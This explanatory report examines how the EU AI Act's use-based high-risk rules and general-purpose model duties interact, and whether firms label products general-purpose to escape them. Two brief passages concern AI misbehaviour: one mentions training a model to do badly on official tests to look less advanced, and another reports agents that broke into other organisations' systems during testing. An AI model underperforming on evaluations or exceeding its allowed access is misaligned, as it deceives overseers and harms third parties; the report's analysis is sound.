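# Oversight rules triggered by use, and whether they push developers towards general-purpose AI

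## How use-based oversight works, and how a general label might escape it

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly regulate how people use the technology, rather than the technology itself. Lawyers call such rules use-based. They place strict duties on software that ranks job applicants or scores loan requests, but few or none on software that recognises songs, even if it works in much the same way. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known example, and Colorado passed a law in 2024 that also sets requirements for "high-risk" AI across many fields.

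A use-based rule depends on knowing what a system is for, and usually the developer states this. A developer that calls its product general-purpose and names no particular use may therefore never trigger the strict duties. The fear is that developers will do this on purpose, and that some will even build general products where they would otherwise have built specialised ones.

### Triggers

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a system, company or study under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, sort AI rules by their trigger. The trigger can be the use of a system, a property of the model inside it (typically the amount of computation used to train it), or a fact about the company (such as its yearly spending on research).

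Almost every trigger is a proxy for harm. Lawmakers have to decide who should take precautions before the harm occurs, so they choose something visible earlier that tends to go with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, since the law relies on proxies all the time, but they see a problem when a firm can change the proxy without changing the danger. They make the point against triggers based on training computation, which give a company reason to keep a model just under the threshold. The same objection applies to triggers based on stated use, and rewriting a brochure costs less than redesigning a training run.

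### Why lawmakers tie duties to use

Use-based oversight is older than AI. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace it to European product safety law, where the same object can face different requirements depending on what the maker sells it for. They give the example of geotextile, a permeable synthetic fabric that builders use to reinforce or drain ground, which must meet one European standard if sold for roads and another if sold for dams. Consumer law can also take intended use into account. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres too tall for the competitions its buyer had in mind, though most buyers would never have noticed.

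General AI models have a far wider range of uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that one model can help choose whom to hire or lend to, write children's stories, draft legal documents and suggest computer code. The risks include discrimination in hiring and lending, unsuitable material and infringement of artists' rights in stories, invented facts and leaked client information in legal drafts, and security holes in code. A rule aimed at the model would have to cover all these uses and could refer only to what they share, such as the model's size, which doesn't track any of these harms in particular. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that such rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

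The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public explanation of the law, gives another reason, specific to AI. Often nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, so a rejected job applicant cannot easily tell whether the rejection was unfair. This problem matters far more in hiring than in song recognition.

Supporters of use-based rules also argue that the rules leave model developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt this, because customers who face compliance costs buy less AI, so the burden reaches developers anyway. Boine and Rolnick have a deeper objection, that danger doesn't depend only on how sensitive the setting is. They say the AI Act's drafters had in mind the statistical scoring tools that made headlines in the 2010s, such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict reoffending. Each of those tools had an obvious purpose. Models with no set purpose can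 do harm too, and a trigger based only on purpose will fit them badly.

### One firm, two products

A software firm could sell personnel departments a tool that reads job applications and ranks them, and advertise it for that purpose. It could instead sell a workplace assistant that answers email, summarises reports and drafts letters, but will also rank applications if a recruiter uploads them and asks. Both products may run on the same model and produce the same ranking, with the same effect on who gets an interview, yet the law may treat them differently. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's reading of the European Commission's current thinking, reports that tools for scoring or ranking candidates will typically count as high-risk. For assistants such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, classification depends on how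 the provider presents the product and who directs its use.

### The vocabulary of the AI Act

The Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. In the hiring case, the software firm is the provider and the employer that buys the product is the deployer.

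A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions for use, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation. If that use falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses in eight areas, the system is normally high-risk and must meet the strictest duties short of a ban. The provider therefore writes the documents on which the system's classification depends. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that people can be expected to try.

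A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model that can itself serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot is a system, and the language model is a component inside it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing current to October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A product therefore gets no exemption for being a general-purpose system. If its intended purpose includes ranking job applicants, its provider faces the same duties as the maker of a specialised ranking tool.

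The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change any of these definitions, but it postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

### Three things people call general-purpose

People use "general-purpose AI" to mean a kind of model, a way of selling a product, or a legal manoeuvre. Arguments about the AI Act often switch between these meanings.

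A model is general-purpose because of how its developer trained it and what it can do as a result. Wang and colleagues put most weight on self-supervision, such as hiding words in a large body of text and training the model to fill them in. To do this well, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't trained on. Anyone with access to a model can check whether it is general in this sense by giving it varied tasks.

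A product is general-purpose when its maker sells it without a stated use, or for so many uses that none stands out. This depends on how the maker documents and markets the product, not on the underlying model. A specialised tool for ranking job applicants may well run on a very general model.

Reframing means describing or designing a system as general-purpose so that a use-based trigger does not apply. The description may be accurate, since an assistant that drafts letters and ranks applicants does serve several purposes. It is still reframing if the firm chose the description or design to avoid the trigger.

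In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) discuss education, another of the Act's high-risk areas. They expect some firms to launch AI for schools as general-purpose technology with education as one of many uses, and so reach the same pupils under fewer requirements. The prediction is plausible, but the argument does not keep models and products separate. The lighter requirements they describe apply to general-purpose models, whereas schools normally buy finished systems. For a finished system, the general-purpose label helps only if it changes the intended purpose. It may not do so, because under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) a broadly presented system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

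Reframing can be legal. Avoidance means staying within the letter of a rule while defeating its aim, and evasion means breaking the rule. Yew and colleagues use an older term, "avoision", for conduct on the border between the two. They list a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. They also mention two cases from the car industry. Chrysler's was avoidance, because it designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck and so escape the heavier environmental requirements for passenger cars. Volkswagen's was evasion, because it fitted devices that cut emissions while a car was under test.

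The line between avoiding the Act and breaking it is less clear for the workplace assistant. A firm that sells a broad product and truthfully describes it as broad is at most avoiding the Act. A firm that excludes recruitment in its terms of service while its sales staff demonstrate the ranking feature to recruiters is much closer to breaking it. Courts have not yet settled where that line falls, and Yew and colleagues concede that some of the strategies they list may fail once judges interpret the Act.

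### What it would take to show that the rules push developers

People who worry about reframing tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the incentive exists, that developers change their labels because of it, and that developers change what they build because of it.

To show that the incentive exists, one has to compare a developer's obligations with and without a named use, estimate the cost of the difference, and allow for the chance that an authority will reject the general label. One also has to subtract the sales lost by not naming a use, which can be large because employers who want recruitment software look for products sold for that purpose. DLA Piper observes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention personnel work, recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions in their marketing, which suggests that naming a use also has benefits.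 Legal texts and cost estimates can show that the incentive exists, but not that any developer acted on it.

Showing that developers change labels requires dated versions of the same product's web pages, contracts and sales material, in which the description grows vaguer while the product stays the same. The timing of the changes should fit the timing of the rule. Because firms constantly rewrite their marketing, the changes should also be compared with those for similar products that the rule does not cover, in another country or line of business. Internal messages about motive would be even better evidence. Yew and colleagues (2025) found little documentation of such conduct under the AI Act and relied on precedents from other fields. The postponement to December 2027 makes evidence harder to find, because anything firms do before then is in anticipation of duties that do not yet bind them.

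The claim that developers change what they build is the hardest to prove. It would take evidence that a firm dropped a ranking feature, shelved a specialised hiring tool or chose a broader design because of the rule. Records of design decisions could show this, and so could a fall in the number of specialised products in regulated fields relative to unregulated ones. A changed label is not enough, since a firm can rewrite its sales page without changing the code.

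### Other reasons to be general, and reasons to be narrow

Any such study would have to separate the effect of the law from a strong trend towards general models that has nothing to do with it. Wang and colleagues explain the technical reasons for that trend. A developer who wants a task-specific model to do a new job usually has to rebuild it. A general model already works, and a customer can adapt it with some further training or just written instructions, without knowing how the original developer made it. The original developer need not know what the customer plans to do with the model, so a developer that states no purpose may simply not know how the model will be used. General models also make commercial sense, because training a large model is expensive and a product that suits every department of a company spreads the expense over more buyers than one that suits only personnel.

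The timing also shows that general models would exist without use-based rules. Boine and Rolnick note that GPT-3, a leading language model of its time with no intended purpose, came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission had already floated a use-based approach in a White Paper in February 2020, but four months is too little time for a policy paper to have shaped a model of that size. The rules may still have made developers more inclined since then to keep their models general, or to describe them that way.

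The AI Act can also push developers away from general-purpose AI, because it places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models and adds further ones for the most powerful. A firm that trains a model for one task in a field Annex III does not list, such as song recognition, avoids both these duties and the rules for listed uses. It therefore has no regulatory reason to broaden its product, and the incentive to look general exists only in the areas Annex III lists.

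Yew and colleagues describe two pressures of this opposite kind. Providers may state a narrow purpose so that a customer who goes beyond it takes over the provider's duties. Developers may also build smaller models, or use a large model to train a small one, to stay below the Act's compute threshold. That threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and is set at 10^25 for the heaviest duties on models. Only the narrow statement of purpose directly opposes reframing, because a smaller model can still do a wide range of tasks.

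## Deciding whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act

Article 6 of the AI Act sets the test for whether an AI system is high-risk. The provider applies the test to its own product before putting it on the market, and market surveillance authorities can check its conclusion later. The provider must determine whether the product is an AI system, whether it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, whether its purpose is on the Annex III list and, if so, whether an exception applies.

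On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 6, which work through dozens of examples, many of them about hiring. The Commission accepted comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it may disagree with the Commission's readings.

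### Whether the product is an AI system

The Act applies to machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer, from the input they receive, how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A system may adapt after release but doesn't have to. Much ordinary software and some automated decision systems fall outside this definition.

The Act covers only systems that "infer". The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that this includes systems that learn from data and systems that reason from facts and rules encoded by human experts. A ranking tool can therefore be covered even if its technology is old. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by the years of experience they typed into a form probably isn't covered, because it infers nothing, even if the employer would reject the same people either way.

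The applicant-ranking tool is an AI system because it reads CVs and estimates who suits the job. The workplace assistant is also an AI system. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are assistants that can carry out actions as well as answer questions, but the Commission expects that they will typically count as AI systems.

### Regulated products and safety components

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Annex I lists these laws. A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent body to assess the product. The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

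In July 2026 the European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component, because legislators thought the old one covered too many systems. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Features that only add convenience, save time or improve performance don't qualify, unless their failure would put someone in danger.

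A component whose failure would injure people is a safety component under the Act, however the provider describes it. The Act has no equivalent test for hiring or lending tools, which it classifies by their stated purpose.

The same reform moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I. AI in machines will mostly fall under machinery law, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that law by 2 August 2028.

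Software that ranks job applicants is not a safety component, and no law in Annex I covers it as a product, so its provider then checks Annex III.

### The Annex III list

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment, worker management and access to self-employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

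A system in one of these areas can be high-risk only if its use is on the closed list for that area. The European Commission defends the short list as a way to spare most systems in these areas an unnecessary burden. When the Commission was preparing its original proposal, the estimate was that 85% of all AI systems would face no requirements under the Act. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a full new law, subject to conditions in the Act.

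Small differences in the facts can determine whether similar software is high-risk. A tool that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, but one that scores companies isn't, even if it also assesses an owner who guarantees the company's loan. A system that detects money laundering is outside the law enforcement list if an accounting firm runs it to meet its own legal duties, but could be on the list if the firm runs it on behalf of the police.

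The entry for hiring, point 4(a), covers systems intended to recruit or select people, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. The Commission's reasons are that hiring is the main way into the labour market and that employers hold more power and information than applicants.

The ranking tool is almost identical to one of the Commission's examples, a product that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can override it, but the Commission still classifies it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The output only has to noticeably influence the choice, for example by putting some applications ahead of others.

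According to the Commission, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by promising that a person will always make the final decision, because human review doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties the Act places on providers of high-risk systems.

The classification can depend on who uses the tool. When a job seeker uses software to rank open vacancies against their CV, the Commission puts it outside point 4(a), because the job seeker starts and controls the process and nobody else sees the result. Similar software is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to rank candidates for its caseworkers.

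The ranking tool's provider advertises it on sales pages for a purpose listed in the Act, so this step is easy. For the workplace assistant, the European Commission's answer depends on whether the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

### The four exceptions and the bar on profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system even though its purpose is on the Annex III list. There is no such exemption for regulated products under Article 6(1). The system must be intended for at least one of these tasks:

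- a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data, filing documents by type or finding duplicates;
- improving the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted text;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
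- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or linking files.

The European Commission reads all four exceptions narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. Software can sort university applications by the level of study applied for, but marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" is more than a procedural task. A tool that improves finished work qualifies only if it doesn't alter anyone's rights or economic position. A preparatory tool can show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but it no longer qualifies if it recommends what to do about a particular claim.

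The justification for the exceptions is that such systems don't materially influence decisions and so pose little risk. The Commission is not entirely consistent about how to apply them. It says a system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate risk assessment, but it also wants providers to interpret the conditions in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. These positions could conflict for a tool that performs a very simple task with large consequences.

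One of the Commission's examples is software that checks an applicant's professional accreditation, such as bar membership, against an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The Commission exempts it because it performs a narrow procedural task, with staff following up any problem by hand. The exemption makes sense if staff do follow up. If they reject everyone marked "not confirmed", a qualified lawyer can miss out on the job because of an error in the register, and the software has substantially influenced the outcome.

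A listed system that profiles people is high-risk, with no exceptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from the grouping.

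The ranking tool is high-risk because none of the exceptions fits it. A score for each candidate is a value judgement about that person, which rules out the procedural and preparatory exceptions, and there is no finished human decision for the tool to improve or audit. Even if an exception did fit, the tool could not use it, because it profiles people by evaluating their suitability from their personal data.

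A system can also lose the exemption by profiling people other than the applicants. The Commission describes a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. Such a system would normally qualify for the exemption on decision patterns, but this one also profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics.

### A tool that only reformats CVs

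Suppose the same firm sells a reduced version of its product that reads CVs in any layout and copies the names, degrees, employers and dates into a standard template, without scoring or ranking anyone.

A tool that reformats CVs is an AI system if it has to infer from free text which words are a job title and which are an employer. It is not a regulated product. It does handle applications during recruitment, and the Commission treats tools of this kind as falling within point 4(a) but exempt under Article 6(3). The Commission's help site for the Act gives a nearly identical example of a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search. The site describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, which hardly matters because a tool can meet both conditions. There is no profiling either, because reformatting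 a CV doesn't evaluate the person who wrote it.

The tool may convert degrees from different countries into standard categories, but it becomes high-risk if it evaluates candidates, either by assessing how well they match the job description or by writing competence profiles that determine who gets shortlisted. The firm can't avoid the high-risk classification by selling the reformatting and the scoring as separate modules of one hiring package, because the Commission would assess them together.

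Search is a less clear case. Recruiters can search the exempt database, yet the Commission classifies as high-risk a sourcing tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, looks through an agency's CV database and other sites, and returns a shortlist. Most modern search engines put the best matches first, which is close to making a shortlist. The Commission doesn't explain how to distinguish a search box from a sourcing tool, so a provider could reasonably draw the line in its own favour.

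The Commission's hiring examples include several pairs of products that differ in one respect:

| Product | Result | One change | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts CVs into a standard format | Exempt | Adds a suitability score | High-risk |
| Drafts job descriptions from requirements a recruiter has set | Exempt | Works out the required skills itself | High-risk |
| Audits past hiring decisions using anonymised records | Exempt | Evaluates individual recruiters as well | High-risk |
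| Matches candidates with vacancies for an agency | High-risk | Works for the job seeker, who alone sees the results | Outside point 4(a) |
| Ranks applicants for an employer | High-risk | Lets a recruiter review and override the ranking | Still high-risk |

### What a high-risk provider has to do

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must:

- set up a risk management system;
- use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria, and check the data for bias;
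- write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and instructions for deployers;
- make sure that the system records logs and that people can oversee it;
- make the system accurate and secure against cyberattack;
- run a quality management system that states which managers and staff are responsible for what;
- carry out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets all these requirements;
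- register the system in a public EU database.

After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. A substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment. Small firms may use simplified documentation, and the 2026 reform extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

The provider of a hiring tool, such as the ranking tool, carries out its own conformity assessment. The European Union notes in the 2026 regulation that, among Annex III systems, outside assessment bodies are currently relevant only for biometrics. A firm that keeps its hiring tool out of the high-risk category therefore avoids a lot of testing and paperwork, and fines for doing them badly, but it would not have faced an independent examination before sale in either case.

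### When the rules apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Other accounts give different dates for the reform, possibly because Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, made its decision on 29 June.

The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products the date is 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The postponement also covers the classification rules in Article 6. Legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

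The Act also has a grace period for older systems. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Selling or putting into service a single unit of that type and model before the date is enough to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

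A firm that starts selling its ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers without taking on the high-risk duties. This gives vendors, whatever they call their products, a reason to release them early and then avoid changing them. Software firms rarely leave products unchanged for long, so the value of the grace period will depend on how large a change authorities consider significant.

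### Providers judge their own exceptions

A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3), and no authority has to approve the decision before the product goes on sale. If the provider is right, neither it nor its customers have any high-risk duties. The provider must document the system's purpose, why that purpose falls under Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people. It must show this assessment to authorities on request and register the system in the EU database.

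In the 2026 reform, the Commission proposed reducing the burden of registering exempt systems. The final regulation keeps the registration obligation, which legislators described as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but removes two items from the information a provider must submit. It does not change the wording of the four exceptions.

The case for the exceptions is that a law covering all recruitment software would include interview schedulers and automatic acknowledgement emails, two of the Commission's examples. Requiring risk management and bias testing for these would cost money and protect hardly anyone. Prior approval would address the worry about self-assessment, but authorities would have to examine thousands of harmless tools, and late preparation by national authorities has already helped to delay the rules.

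Critics, including the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, object that the Act relies too heavily on companies to assess themselves. The provider gains from an exemption and knows the most about the product, so an authority challenging the decision starts at a disadvantage. The guidelines interpret the exemptions narrowly, which would restrain a self-interested provider, but they aren't binding. Applicants rejected by a wrongly exempted tool are unlikely to know that the tool exists.

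There are some safeguards, but they all operate after the product is on the market and depend on someone noticing a problem. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine a classification, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules. The European Commission encourages employers to look up an exemption in the database before buying. If the same company or corporate group developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the new regulation generally gives supervision to the AI Office, a Commission body, instead of national authorities.

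The registration duty at least helps authorities find systems whose providers rely on an exception, since those providers must acknowledge that the system's purpose is on the Annex III list and register in a database. A provider that maintains its product has no Annex III purpose doesn't have to register it or write an assessment under Article 6(3). A firm that wants to avoid attention therefore benefits more from a general-purpose label than from an exception, provided that authorities accept the label.

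## What the general-purpose rules require, and what a developer saves by not naming a use

A developer that avoids the AI Act's high-risk rules by keeping its product general may still fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models. How much the developer saves depends on whether those rules apply to it and how demanding they are.

### Duties on every general-purpose model

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to:

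- document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give firms that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Most of these duties are paperwork. Unlike the duties on the maker of a hiring tool, none of them requires the provider to make the model accurate or fair at any particular task.

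Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or makes firms apply for a separate licence once they have a certain number of users.

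### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which a developer can't easily measure, so the Commission's guidelines offer an indicator. A model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. The Commission chose computation because it reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality.

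A model's capabilities override the indicator. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech is above the threshold and produces text, but the Commission doesn't consider it general-purpose because transcription is all it does well. It also excludes a model that only writes songs from lyrics. Conversely, an unusually versatile model below the threshold is still general-purpose.

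The definition also applies no matter how the developer markets the model. A developer that trains a versatile language model and calls it a specialist recruitment model still has the Article 53 duties. The developer's label therefore matters much less for a model than for a finished system.

### The 10^25 presumption of systemic risk

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The concern is large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that could spread through the many products built on one model. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, and can change the figure as technology advances.

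Under Article 55 the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan in advance how much computing power they will use, so the Commission expects many of these notices before training has finished, and tells developers to estimate the total computing power before they start.

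A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computation used to build it, but it must provide the evidence. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers them part of how the provider manages a risk that still exists.

### Firms that adapt someone else's model

Most firms that sell software to recruiters or schools license a large model and adapt it rather than train their own. The European Commission treats such a firm as the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training computation. If a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, a customer would have to use more than 10^25 operations on further training before the model duties applied to it.

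Customers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. When they don't, they can use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels. A firm that does reach them has to document only its own changes, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case the firm takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

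If the software firm with the ranking tool and the workplace assistant licensed a language model and trained it further on a few million office documents, it would be far below the threshold for model duties. The company that built the model would have those duties, and the software firm would have only the duties that apply to its finished products.

### The Code of Practice and the first enforcement

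The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out measures for meeting Articles 53 and 55, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among its signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported in 2025. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

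The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the first choice and formal powers as a fallback.

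This restraint did not last long. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, and asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor use.

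In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, arguing that its exemption for research covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before release, but the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting at its main training run and expect systemic-risk precautions from then on. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the outcome will affect how effective the Act's duties for general-purpose models are.

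None of the questions reported so far concern whether a general model ranks job applicants fairly. A regulator that checks whether a model could be stolen or has dangerous capabilities may not notice how a recruiter uses a product built on it.

### Model duties and system duties compared

| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | General-purpose AI system with no high-risk use |
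|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Stated purpose, or a role in a regulated product | What the model can do | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Contact with people, or generated content |
| Main duties | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight, accuracy, conformity assessment | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Tell users they are dealing with AI; mark generated content |
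| Main enforcer | National authorities | AI Office | AI Office | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Start date | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in regulated products | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

A company can be in several columns at once. If it puts its own general-purpose model into its own product, the European Commission applies the model duties as well as the system duties. A developer that builds a model and sells it inside a hiring tool therefore has both sets of duties, and calling the model general-purpose removes neither.

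A workplace assistant with no high-risk purpose is a general-purpose AI system. Its provider mainly has to make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine and that generated content is labelled, duties that the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) explains. If the provider licensed its model from someone else, it has no duties for the model either. It then has almost none of the obligations of a specialised tool's provider, even if recruiters use the assistant to rank applicants.

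Until December 2027, firms that train their own general-purpose models have more duties than the maker of a specialised hiring tool, because the general-purpose rules are already in force and the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

### Selling an education product as general-purpose

Yew and colleagues include this gap in a wider classification of ways to get around the Act, which they divide into three groups:

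- Some strategies take a product outside the Act's scope, for instance by putting a person between the software and the decision so that the firm can deny that the system is autonomous. The precedent is seed producers who used radiation and chemicals to alter crops when the EU began regulating genetic modification, and so made similar seeds that the rules didn't cover.
- Others use an exemption, by presenting commercial work as research or releasing a model as "open" on restrictive terms. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from whaling rules.
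- The rest move a product into a category with lighter duties. A developer might train a model to do badly on official tests so that it doesn't look advanced, or an education company might present its product as general-purpose.

Later guidance has weakened some of these strategies. The paper appeared in June 2025, when it was largely unclear to firms what "free and open-source" meant in the Act's exemption for open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, published the following month, several of the restrictive licences that worried the researchers do not qualify for the exemption.

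The education example relies on the fact that the Act requires more of a high-risk system than of any general-purpose model, even one with systemic risk. But schools buy finished systems, and a system intended to mark exams is high-risk whatever the firm calls the model inside it.

The argument works better for general-purpose systems. A firm could sell schools a general assistant without mentioning marking, and leave teachers to find out for themselves that it can mark essays. The firm would avoid the high-risk duties if authorities accepted that marking was not an intended purpose.

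Not everything in education is high-risk, either. The Annex III list covers deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A tutor that explains fractions and doesn't assess the pupil is outside the list, however it is labelled. Its maker has no high-risk duties to avoid, so the incentive not to name a use is limited to products that grade, sort or monitor pupils.

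Yew and colleagues add in a footnote that the shift may already be happening, since companies now offer schools AI that they describe as general-purpose. Companies also sell these products to banks, hospitals and law firms, so their presence in schools is weak evidence of the Act's effect.

### Whether the Act is harder on specialists

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that the Act restricts some specialised models more than models that claim to be general. They find this as absurd as letting a general practitioner operate on eyes more freely than an ophthalmologist, since medicine places more limits on less specialised doctors. They blame lobbying by the companies that make large models.

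The complaint is accurate for some products. A small program that only grades exams will have to meet all the high-risk duties, while a much more capable assistant that can also grade exams may not. The complaint is inaccurate for specialised models outside the listed uses, such as weather or chess models, because their developers have none of the model duties, however much computation went into the models.

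The medical comparison also leaves out purpose. Under the Act, a general practitioner who advertised eye surgery would need everything the ophthalmologist needs. But a rule that depends on advertising will miss the troubling case, a doctor who never mentions eye surgery and performs it when patients ask.

Lobbying can't explain the whole pattern either. The Commission's 2021 proposal already had the strict duties on listed uses, such as exam grading, but no duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added duties for those models during the negotiations, and lobbying may have kept the additions light.

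El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a more useful point, that it is hard to say what a use is. When a social media platform uses a language model to translate messages, the use could be "social media", "translation" or simply "predicting the next word". The more broadly one describes the use, the more general the system appears. A provider drafting its instructions can likewise call a CV-ranking feature "ranking documents". The researchers prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, which would make a workplace assistant general and a CV ranker specialised, however they are marketed. But this test measures only generality, so an authority could not use it to judge whether one of the tasks is dangerous.

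### What compliance costs

Yew and colleagues argue that avoiding the rules appeals to developers because complying is expensive. They report estimates of up to €400,000 or, "put differently", up to 17% added to development costs. These two maximums are equal only when development costs about €2.4 million, far more than many firms spend on a piece of software.

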